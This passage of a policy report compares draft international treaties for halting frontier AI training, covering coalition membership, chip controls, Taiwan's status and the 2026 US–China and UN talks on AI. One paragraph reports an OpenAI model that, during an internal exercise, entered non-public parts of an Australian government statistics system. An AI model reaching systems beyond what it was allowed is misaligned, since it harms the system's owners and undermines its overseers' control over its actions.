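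Scher and colleagues want wide membership. They expect nearly all other states to follow the two powers into the agreement, some for security or access to AI computing and others under threat of sanctions. States with special leverage over AI might win a seat on the Council, but the draft leaves that to bargaining. In the meantime, the Council can invite selected governments to its debates and show them sensitive information without giving them a vote.

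An appendix describes how the two powers might get there. The authors call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

1. The two leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries start tracking chips and talk to other interested governments.
2. They set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems, and notify each other before major training runs. Other states can begin voluntary disclosures in the same format.
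3. They lead negotiations on the training ban and test ways to verify how chips are being used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.

Two further stages cover safety research during the halt and the eventual return to development. A standby agreement would in effect pause between the third and fourth stages, with the text settled and the inspection methods tested. Other governments would already be disclosing data by then, but Washington and Beijing would still have led the negotiations on the hardest terms.

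### The same clauses with more voters

Most of the MIRI text would work without a two-member council. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a multilateral version, published on the If Anyone Builds It website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It is undated but probably predates the MIRI text. The two drafts have the same training limits and mostly the same articles on chips, but their governing bodies are completely different. In the multilateral version, every party has one vote in a yearly conference, and a 15-member council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states.

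An older draft treaty, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), is also open to all states from the start. It would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. This avoids the CTBT's requirement that 44 listed states ratify first, but it means that two states with no frontier training runs, such as Iceland and Fiji, could bring the treaty into force by themselves. The draft would also ban the possession and use of systems above the limit, so users would have lost access to GPT-4. The MIRI draft lets people keep existing models.

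| | MIRI's US–China draft | Multilateral version | 2023 draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main limit on training | 10^24 operations | 10^24 operations | 10^24 operations |
| Who governs | United States and China, with room for more | All parties, and a council of 15 | Yearly conference, with an agency to follow |
| Who can amend the text | The Council, by consensus | All parties, if none objects | No rule |
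| Who approves challenge inspections | The Council, by consensus | A majority of the council | Left to later talks |
| AI chip exports to non-parties | Refused by default | Refused by default | No rule |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 12 months | 6 months |

The small council is faster at amending the main text but slower at making lasting changes to the training limit, which would need revising far more often. Washington and Beijing could quickly rewrite the main text of MIRI's US–China draft, whereas a single objection would stop an amendment to the multilateral version. In both versions, the head of the technical body can change the training limit immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. Keeping the change after that requires the consent of both governments under the US–China draft, but only a majority of the council under the multilateral one. China could therefore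 block a lasting move to a stricter limit under the US–China draft, but would probably be outvoted under the multilateral one.

Miotti's most useful idea for a standby agreement is an article requiring each party to write an emergency plan for quickly stopping a training run or cutting off access to a dangerous model, and to test the plan at regular intervals. Governments would learn from these tests how long a shutdown takes, before having to order a real one.

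### The arithmetic of outsiders

Scher and colleagues' two estimates, six months for an American pause and a couple of years for a joint one, follow a simple rule. Let *L* be the number of months that a state outside the halt needs to reach the level at which the parties stopped. The time bought, *T*, is the smallest *L* among all the outsiders:

*T* = min(*L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃, …)

*T* is the time until somebody outside the agreement catches up with today's frontier. It may differ from the time until a catastrophe, because nobody knows how far today's frontier is from superintelligence. If the outsider then advances as fast as the parties would have, the halt has delayed superintelligence by *T*. If the outsider has fewer chips, it would advance more slowly and the delay would be longer.

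Suppose China is six months behind the United States, and three other states, A, B and C, are 24, 30 and 48 months behind. The figures for China and A match the estimates by Scher and colleagues, and those for B and C are invented.

| States that halt | Fastest outsider | Months bought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | China | 6 |
| United States, A, B, C | China | 6 |
| United States, China | A | 24 |
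| United States, China, B, C | A | 24 |
| United States, China, A | B | 30 |
| United States, China, A, B | C | 48 |
| A, B, C | United States | 0 |

A new member adds time only if it was the fastest outsider. China adds 18 months by joining, but B adds nothing until A has joined. A coalition that recruits the states that are easiest to persuade can therefore grow for years without adding any time.

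The campaigner Guerreschi, who is raising money to promote a US–China treaty, likewise argues that a hundred signatures would not matter without those two countries. The arithmetic supports this claim. Guerreschi also doubts that either country's leader would accept a treaty led by others, but that is too strong as a general rule for China. China signed the CTBT and joined the Paris Agreement, which was negotiated in talks open to all states.

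The formula's weakness is that it treats each lag as fixed. China's lag would probably grow during an American pause, since Chinese developers learn from American models. An outsider's lag could shrink if researchers moved there, and MIRI warns that even a few could help a project disproportionately. Some states matter because they can change other states' lags. The Netherlands is far from the fastest outsider, so its accession adds nothing in the table, but a Dutch ban on exporting chipmaking machines could add years to the lags of A, B and C.

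### Four months to build a data centre

A lag of two years is plausible for a state that has to assemble nearly everything. Finke considers a more worrying case, in which a state outside the agreement already has the chips and is starting to build. The fastest planned schedule for building a gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, is 12 months. The fastest frontier facility so far took around four months to build. If training then took three months, a state with the chips and enough good engineers could catch up in seven to 15 months.

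Finke bases the four-month notice period on that scenario. The period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements Finke cites. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

The MIRI draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Finke's proposal would let the parties stay ahead of a dangerous state outside the agreement, while Scher and colleagues want the parties to stop it.

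Finke's rule makes the halt more fragile, because one suspicious building site could lead everyone to resume training. But MIRI's rule is not very credible, because a great power that had decided to leave would be very unlikely to surrender its chips, and nobody could easily force it to. The rule might still be useful against smaller members.

### Suppliers, hosts and other developers

The best reason to widen a US–China agreement early is to include the countries in the chip supply chain. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and perhaps only two or three of its plants can run the process that most AI chips use. ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines gives the Netherlands leverage too. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. MIRI does not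 name Japan, but it should, since Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in chipmaking and the machines that apply them.

A coalition of suppliers is easier to assemble than a coalition of developers, because an outsider needs all of these inputs, whereas one missing developer can undo the halt. But a supplier's refusal to sell takes time to have an effect. If the Netherlands joined and Taiwan did not, TSMC could keep making chips on the machines it already had.

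Countries that host large data centres pose a different problem. Some, such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, have attracted foreign companies that want computing power. A host outside the agreement could undermine a halt even without a frontier developer of its own, because a company from a party state could quietly move its training there. An export ban would come too late for chips already installed. Each new host also increases the number of governments whose participation is crucial. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that concentrating AI computing in fewer places reduces that number.

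State A might also turn out to be a country with AI developers, such as France or Britain. France has Mistral. Google DeepMind is American-owned, but its headquarters are in London, so Britain has many people who know how to train a frontier model. Finke assumes the members would be China plus NATO, which would include France, Britain and the Netherlands but leave out Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. That is a serious gap for an agreement that depends on controlling chips.

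### How to bind Taiwan

Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could follow the agreement without being a party, as it does with the NPT. Taiwan has declared that it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with the United States.

The precedent is good, but the draft's claim that Taiwan never signed the NPT is wrong. The Republic of China signed it in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, before Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations and the IAEA. The three-way agreement preserved inspections that Taipei had already accepted. An AI agreement would need a new commitment from Taipei, and Beijing would be part of the negotiations.

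Three clauses of the draft would cause particular trouble:

- Chinese inspectors would have to be present in Taiwanese data centres to approve medium-sized training runs.
- Parties must normally refuse to sell chips and chipmaking machines to anyone outside a party state. If Taiwan counted as outside, the rule could cut TSMC off from ASML.
- If Taiwan counted as inside, the Council would have to approve each transfer of chipmaking machines by consensus, which would give Beijing a veto over the growth of Taiwan's most important industry.

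Inspectors from third countries could solve the first problem. For the other two, the text could give Taiwan an exemption like the one the ozone treaty gives compliant non-parties, and could exclude replacement machines from the veto. Taipei could also deposit its commitment in Washington alone, under an arrangement like the 1963 test ban treaty's three depositaries. Beijing has not agreed to any of these ideas, and it might prefer to claim that its own signature covered Taiwan. If it did, the United States would have to choose between the agreement and its relationship with Taipei. Because TSMC is so important, negotiators should settle how the agreement covers Taiwan before they publish a text.

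### Can an incomplete coalition be enough?

MIRI concedes that states outside an agreement could do a lot of damage. They might build superintelligence themselves, hire away researchers, host secret projects for party states, or undercut companies that have to pay for compliance. The agreement would then slow down only the cautious. Small countries might also hesitate to join early, when few members would be sharing the cost of monitoring many outsiders.

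MIRI's case for going ahead anyway depends mostly on controlling the supply of chips. The parties would sell none to outsiders, whose existing chips would gradually break down or become obsolete. If the United States, China and their close allies all took part, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to produce state-of-the-art chips. Party states would also forbid their citizens to fund, teach or assist prohibited research anywhere in the world, and would pay for safer jobs for former AI researchers. Members would get access to supervised computing power and would ban imports of outsiders' AI services.

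The argument depends largely on that last condition. A coalition of both powers and all their close allies leaves out only the states that matter least, so the argument is much stronger for that group than for the United States and China alone.

The stock of old chips is also a bigger problem than MIRI suggests. Scher and colleagues put the useful life of an AI chip at a few years, which is at least as long as the couple of years of delay that a US–China halt might provide. They also calculate that 10,000 H100s, working efficiently at low precision, could perform 10^24 operations in 1.2 days. An outsider with those chips would need about 70 times as long, or roughly twelve weeks, for a run as large as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost a little over $300 million.

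This is within reach of many governments and quite a few companies. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres down to about 10,000 H100s, so the smallest cluster that could repeat such a run in a few months is close to the smallest those services could reliably detect. Smuggling narrows the margin further, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s had already reached China illegally.

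When trade measures fail, the MIRI draft allows force. A party with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. It can act alone, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Other parties promise not to treat this as aggression, but states outside the agreement have made no such promise. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Many governments would answer that this right applies to armed attacks, and that training a model is not one.

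MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance between former rivals, and finds shortcomings in the more common analogy with nuclear non-proliferation. The alliance is the better comparison because the agreement relies so much on force. Yet MIRI's examples of how to handle outsiders, North Korea and Iran, are both non-proliferation cases, and heavy sanctions did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. If one superintelligence anywhere would be fatal, as MIRI believes, a method that sometimes fails is not good enough. Threats of force would also be much less credible against India, Russia or another nuclear-armed outsider.

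A partial halt can still be useful despite these objections. Even an agreement that delayed the fastest outsider by two years would give safety researchers two more years. But the objections suggest that the founders should focus on the few states with chips, factories or talent, and worry much less about the total number of members.

### A coalition of middle powers

Some supporters of a halt want middle powers to write their own agreement. They argue that these countries have little control over how the superpowers handle the risks, and could lose their sovereignty to whichever one built superintelligence first. They say the middle powers should therefore jointly deter anyone, including the United States and China, from building it. The agreement could borrow its inspection rules from the MIRI draft.

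By the formula above, such a coalition would gain no time on the day it was signed, because both leading developers would be outside it. Its value would depend on putting pressure on them. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could in principle do this by withholding chips and chipmaking machines from both superpowers. But American companies already own enormous numbers of chips, so even a complete embargo would slow them only gradually.

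The coalition would also be hard to hold together. The United States could make each member a different offer or threat, and Taiwan and South Korea rely on it for their defence. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but governments would accept them only if they were already deeply worried about superintelligence.

Forethought recommends a different strategy for middle powers, one without a halt. They would forgo building frontier AI, invest in factories, robots and semiconductors, and keep any nuclear deterrents they have. They would use that leverage to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to crush them. This strategy requires less of the superpowers than a halt, but it does not slow them down.

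Middle powers probably have more influence if they bargain as a group over a US–China text than if they draft a rival one. For example, the four chip suppliers could agree among themselves to join only in return for Council seats. Washington and Beijing would find that demand hard to refuse if they wanted the export ban to work.

### What changes while the halt is dormant

None of these drafts contains a rule for activating a halt. In a standby version of the MIRI text, the bans on large training runs and restricted research would stay inactive while the articles on chip monitoring took effect.

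The waiting period would be very useful for inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect governments to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. They allow two years for the smallest clusters covered, those just above 16. Article V of the same draft gives parties only 120 days to find and consolidate all covered clusters, which looks unrealistic beside this timetable. Even the first-day target depends on states having already tracked large clusters.

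States outside the agreement could also keep building while the halt is dormant. Suppose a state needs four months to build a data centre and three to train a model. If it finishes the data centre before activation, the coalition would have three months instead of seven before that state could finish training a model. A published standby text might even encourage the state to hurry, since it would know that its supply of chips could end at any time. Developers inside the coalition would have a similar reason to start their largest training runs early.

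The training limit would also become less strict every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After two dormant years, a limit of 10^24 operations would allow a system as capable as one that needed 9 × 10^24 operations when the drafters set the limit. To keep the limit equally strict, they would have to cut it to about 10^23, and the smallest cluster worth monitoring would shrink from 16 H100s to fewer than two. The MIRI draft bans research on better algorithms for this reason, but in a standby agreement that ban would be dormant too.

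MIRI's researchers would rather halt AI development now than wait. The notes to the draft agreement in If Anyone Builds It consider smaller steps that would keep a later shutdown possible, but recommend against them on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, stopping further training is no longer enough, and inspectors must also control how people run it. These are good reasons to activate a halt early, but weaker reasons to refuse a standby agreement, since the same researchers accept that governments are not yet willing to halt.

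Deciding who can activate the halt is harder. The Council's consensus rule would give Washington and Beijing a veto each. Majority rule on a 15-member council would make activation easier, but it would let eight governments without frontier developers shut down the American and Chinese AI industries, which neither country is likely to accept.

The thirty-day emergency rule in the MIRI draft suggests a compromise. Either power, or the head of the technical body, could order a halt that would lapse after thirty days unless both governments confirmed it. In a false alarm, each side would lose a month of training, but people could keep using existing models. The agreement would have to specify whether one government can cancel the order before the thirty days are over, which the MIRI text leaves unclear. Article III keeps emergency changes in effect for thirty days but also gives each Council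 member a veto over the technical body, and according to MIRI's later account, the changes last unless the Council objects.

If only the United States and China could start or end the halt, the other parties would have the most to fear. They would have registered their chips and admitted inspectors without gaining any say over the halt's timing. Worse, the ban on selling chips to outsiders might already be in force while American and Chinese companies continued training. Countries outside the standby agreement would then have fair grounds to call it a cartel that protected its founders' lead. Drafters could address this by making the export ban expire on a fixed date unless the two powers had by then activated the halt or accepted some limit on their own training.

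## US–China talks and universal forums on AI: what each could carry

No government has adopted any of these drafts. A halt agreement would therefore have to come out of existing talks or wait for new ones. The United States and China have discussed AI on and off since 2023, and in July 2026 the United Nations held the first AI forum open to all 193 of its members. Nobody has committed to a halt in either set of talks.

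### From California to Beijing

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments would discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials then met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The two delegations came for different reasons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team and saw the talks as a way to manage AI risks. The Chinese team included officials from several ministries and the internet regulator, but Beijing seemed to value the talks more as a way to steady relations with Washington, as it had once valued climate talks.

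In Geneva, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks while Biden was president.

The leaders themselves went a little further in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of either government, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and neither offered the other any way to check. Still, both countries publicly accepted a limit on the use of AI.

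President Trump revived the talks when he visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced a few days later that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. Guo gave no date or agenda. Stanford University's DigiChina project asked specialists about the visit, and its introduction to their answers, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

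### Why trade negotiators are discussing AI

The diplomats and security officials who went to Geneva no longer run the talks. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, noted around the time of the Beijing summit that trade negotiators were now coordinating AI matters on both sides. They thought this was because the trade teams met more often and more reliably than anyone else, and they expected the agenda to lean towards trade, including export controls.

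On 24 September, the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced that China and the United States had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The ministry was presumably counting only talks held under the trade mechanism, since officials had already discussed AI in Geneva two years earlier.

One advantage of this arrangement for a halt agreement is that trade negotiators deal with export controls, so the Americans could offer access to chips in return for limits on training. That offer may be worth less than it seems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for NVIDIA's H200, the best chip it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent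 says* (2026). China might care more about renting computing power abroad, which the US government restricted that month.

The disadvantage is that the US and China now negotiate AI alongside tariffs, which they quarrel about constantly. In September they extended their trade truce by only two months. If the truce collapsed, the AI talks could easily stop too.

### Two versions of the September agreement

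Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Afterwards each government published its own account of what the presidents had agreed about AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
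| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alerts | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |

The White House and Chinese government accounts match closely except in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has proposed "super intelligence" instead. The White House wrote that both sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese government continued to write "AI".

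Differences in terminology matter little in an exchange of views, but they would matter in a treaty. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which the MIRI draft aims to prevent. American officials now use almost the same word for AI in general, so if negotiators borrowed an article on superintelligence from an existing draft, the two governments could understand it quite differently. A limit expressed as a number of operations would avoid this problem.

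Officials left most of the substance for later. A person close to the Chinese negotiators told 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific questions in November. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave three topics:

- a shared way of classifying AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
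- rules for reporting incidents, covering which ones to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report
- a wider setting for the discussion, in which more countries have a voice.

Bessent described a different agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The incident channel was the only item on both agendas. Bessent did not mention giving other countries a voice, and the Chinese government's public summary left out testing before release.

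The definitions in a halt agreement would need this kind of risk classification, and a government that had seen how the other tested its models could more easily judge the other's warnings. One Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina called a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow steps, such as technical exchanges on testing, agreement on terminology, and exercises in which both sides rehearse an AI emergency. Negotiators could do all of this without mentioning a halt, and it would still make a halt agreement quicker to write.

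### An alarm with no agreed trigger

The incident channel is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed to build. Some commentators compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has announced who will staff it, which incidents each side must report, or how to respond to an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

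An incident that OpenAI disclosed shows how hard the criteria would be to write. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached any individual's records. The damage was small, but the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been serious. A threshold based on harm would exclude this incident, while one based on loss of control would include it but probably produce a great many alerts.

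The incident also affected Australia, whose officials needed a warning more than Chinese officials did. Nothing in the September statements suggests that Washington or Beijing would have to give them one.

A standby halt agreement could use the reporting rules to help trigger a halt. Once both governments had agreed on what counts as a serious loss of control and how quickly to report it, they could add that a report of the worst kind starts a short halt. But a government that knew a report might stop its own companies' training would have a reason not to make one, so drafters might prefer to let the country receiving the report decide whether to ask for a halt.

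A hotline does not lead to a treaty by itself. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on theirs in June 1963, weeks before the test ban talks in Moscow, but it did nothing to settle their argument about inspections.

### Shenzhen and the exchange due in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry also said Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but it did not describe any mechanism the two had agreed on.

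Bessent gave CNBC a more specific account the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", which is a much narrower rule because many military decisions are minor. Some defensive weapons already fire faster than a person could approve each shot.

If Bessent's account is right, the understanding extends the 2024 statement from nuclear weapons to large military operations in general. Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions human control but no agreement about the armed forces. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

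It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a date. A week later, a caption in a Caixin opinion article, Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next dialogue as planned for that month. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that it had happened. Officials may have met quietly, since the Chinese Commerce Ministry disclosed the September dialogue only after it was over. They may also count the Shenzhen summit, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue, as the exchange. Or they may have missed the date.

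A missed date would not mean much on its own, because the presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December, for the fourth time in 2026. But it would fit a pattern: since 2023, leaders have made promises on AI faster than officials have carried them out. None of those promises limits how either country trains its models.

### All 193 countries in Geneva

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, and its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discussed AI's opportunities, unequal access to it, its safety, and human rights and oversight. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the session in detail.

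The session was for discussion, and nobody tried to negotiate a treaty. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, concluded afterwards that building human rights into AI governance would take practical work, not only new declarations. A second session will be held in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has not yet authorised any after that.

Six months of consultations before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. That would make it harder for a universal negotiation to produce a strict halt. Most governments came to Geneva wanting more AI, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for guaranteed access for developing countries. These governments might accept a halt that let them keep using existing models and helped them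 get computing power, but they would probably spend much of the negotiation on that help.

The Assembly also created a scientific panel of 40 members, with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, as co-chairs. In its first report, presented in Geneva, the panel found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling about every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. It warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence of a danger is clear.

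But the co-chairs chose not to recommend policies, because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. That was probably wise for a new panel that needs the trust of both Washington and Beijing. It means the panel will not draft a treaty, but it could still support one, for example by advising on when to lower the limit on training, a job that the MIRI draft gives to officials who answer to the two powers.

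The panel also reported that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. On these figures, the United States alone would meet a two-thirds threshold like the ozone treaty's, and only a threshold above 85% would guarantee China's participation.

### The Shanghai organisation and the American chip coalition

China is also building its own forum. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Asia Times counted 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, that formed AI partnerships with China there. The two numbers agree if the 29 include China. WAICO's headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

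The United States is not a member, so WAICO could not write a halt agreement that stopped the leading developers. Chinese officials also describe its purpose differently, as helping countries cooperate on innovation. The US and Chinese presidents had already agreed to an AI dialogue in May, which counts against some Chinese commentators' claim that the partnerships had worried Washington into seeking AI talks in September.

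The American counterpart is Pax Silica, a coalition the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Ten partners, including the Netherlands, Germany and the European Union, joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Japan and South Korea had signed earlier. Taiwan endorsed the coalition's principles in a separate joint statement, which is another possible model for including it in an AI agreement.

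Pax Silica therefore brings together nearly all the suppliers whose cooperation a halt would need, and is the closest thing to a ready-made small coalition. But its declaration is not binding, and its members joined to buy and sell chips. At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. The same governments might be willing to restrict sales to outsiders during a halt, but nobody has asked them to.

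Pax Silica and WAICO could be useful after a US–Chinese deal even if neither helped to write it. When the United States and the Soviet Union promoted the NPT, they each lobbied their own allies. Together, the two groups have about 50 signatories that either the United States or China is already used to persuading.

### What governments say they want

The American government is the most openly opposed to universal rules. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. The United States sent only a White House adviser to the Geneva dialogue, and the adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth.

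This leaves little room for a bilateral agreement, though more than for a universal one. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argued in November that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A halt would prevent American laboratories from extending their lead, so the US government would have to change its mind about the race before agreeing to one, whichever forum it used.

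China supports both routes. On 28 September, Guo said that China wanted the UN to play a central role in governing AI and was also willing to keep talking to the United States, Xinhua reported. These positions are compatible. Bilateral talks give China direct access to the leading AI power, and the UN gives it a large audience of developing countries that it wants to lead.

Sceptics can reply that China risks nothing by supporting UN rules as long as the United States is sure to refuse them. China's 1963 demand for a world conference on nuclear weapons was similarly safe. The bilateral talks are a better test of what China would accept. There it has made fairly serious proposals for shared risk categories and reporting rules with consequences, although the source for these is a commentary, not an official text.

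Middle powers and developing countries complain mainly that others are deciding for them. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. The scientific panel said in July that the divide between countries is partly about who can influence how AI develops, not only who can use it. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned in January 2026 that middle powers without a seat at the table would be on the menu. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies.

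The Geneva dialogue partly addressed this complaint. Tanner and colleagues report that several unnamed experts at a discussion later that month considered it a qualified success, and more than one thought it was the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract and could not see what would come next, especially with a new UN secretary-general due to take over. Both views are reasonable, because the meeting gave smaller countries a hearing but made no decisions for them to influence.

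Some of the pressure for slower development has come from the AI company staff who signed the July statement. They cannot commit their employers, let alone a government, but their request for tools to slow AI down was modest. A bilateral dialogue on testing and incidents could take up part of it without either side agreeing to slow down. By September, calls for stricter rules from prominent people in technology and politics had been growing for weeks. The presidents responded with a channel for reporting accidents but did not limit development.

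### How far each forum could take a text

A forum needs a mandate to negotiate, people who can draft, the right countries taking part, and a way to adopt the result. No existing forum has all of these.

| Forum | What it may do now | Who could draft | Important countries present | How it could adopt a text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China dialogue | Exchange views and set up incident alerts | Trade officials, with technical help | Both leading developers, but no chip suppliers apart from the United States | The two presidents agree |
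| UN Global Dialogue | Hold one more session, in May 2027 | Nobody yet | All UN members, but not Taiwan | It has no power to adopt a treaty, but the General Assembly could open treaty talks |
| WAICO | Promote cooperation among members | A staff that China is still organising | China | Members would have to agree to take on the subject |
| Pax Silica | Secure supply chains and promote growth | The US State Department | The United States and the main chip suppliers, but not China | Each government chooses whether to sign |

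The bilateral dialogue would be the quickest way to an agreed text if both presidents wanted one. They met three times between May and November, so they could settle disputes that officials could not. They could also start with something much shorter than a treaty, such as a joint statement that they would prepare rules for stopping dangerous training runs. Drafting is the weak point, because officials ran out of time in September even to discuss how to classify risks, and a halt agreement raises far harder questions. The two governments would need to bring back the technical and security specialists who went to Geneva in 2024, or set up a separate team.

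A universal text would take longer both to start and to finish. The General Assembly can order treaty negotiations by a vote, so American opposition would not prevent them. The large powers disagreed over the UN's cybercrime convention, and it took five years from the Assembly's order in December 2019 to adoption in December 2024. States that wanted an AI halt could go faster by meeting without the United States, as the states that negotiated the 2017 nuclear ban did without the nuclear powers. But their text would then leave out three quarters of the capacity of the largest AI supercomputers.

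The two presidents could easily complete the second stage, signature, but their successors would find the agreement harder to respect. American negotiators could avoid a Senate vote by calling the text a political commitment or an executive agreement, as Obama did with the Paris Agreement. Such a text could be ready within weeks, but a later president could drop it as quickly. The UN has no advantage at this stage, because the United States would face the same choice about whether to go through the Senate when signing a universal treaty.

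An agreement needs domestic approval to enter into force, which none of these forums can provide. A bilateral agreement would need approval only in the United States and China, and a universal one would be of little use without approval in both.

No forum is close to producing a halt agreement that governments could activate. The incident channel could supply the contact points once the two governments decide who will answer it. The US government has little else prepared. A June 2026 executive order lets developers voluntarily give it up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing and gives officials no procedure for stopping a training run.

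Neither country lets the other's inspectors count its chips. The nearest thing to a shared register is a tracking platform that the State Department has proposed for the Pax Silica coalition, which would follow shipments of chips and minerals through ports. It will begin as a pilot in Panama. The platform is meant to speed up trade and would not cover chips already in data centres, but the suppliers could extend it to record which country each new AI chip goes to. That record would be useful to have before a halt, and the coalition could start it without waiting for China.

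## Speed, later joining and holdouts compared across the cases

Ten agreements reached since 1963 allow a rough comparison of small-group and open negotiations. Two to five states wrote each of the first five agreements in the table, and dozens or more negotiated each of the rest.

| Agreement | States that wrote the text | Earlier failed talks | Time to an agreed text | From text to entry into force | Main outsiders, and how long after the text they stayed out |
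| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 3 | 55 months | 10 days | 2½ months | France and China, permanently |
| NPT, 1968 | 2, with changes for others | About 1 year | 21 months | 21 months | France and China, 24 years; India, Pakistan and Israel, permanently |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 2 | 2 years | 33 months | 6 months | China and others, which had no way to join |
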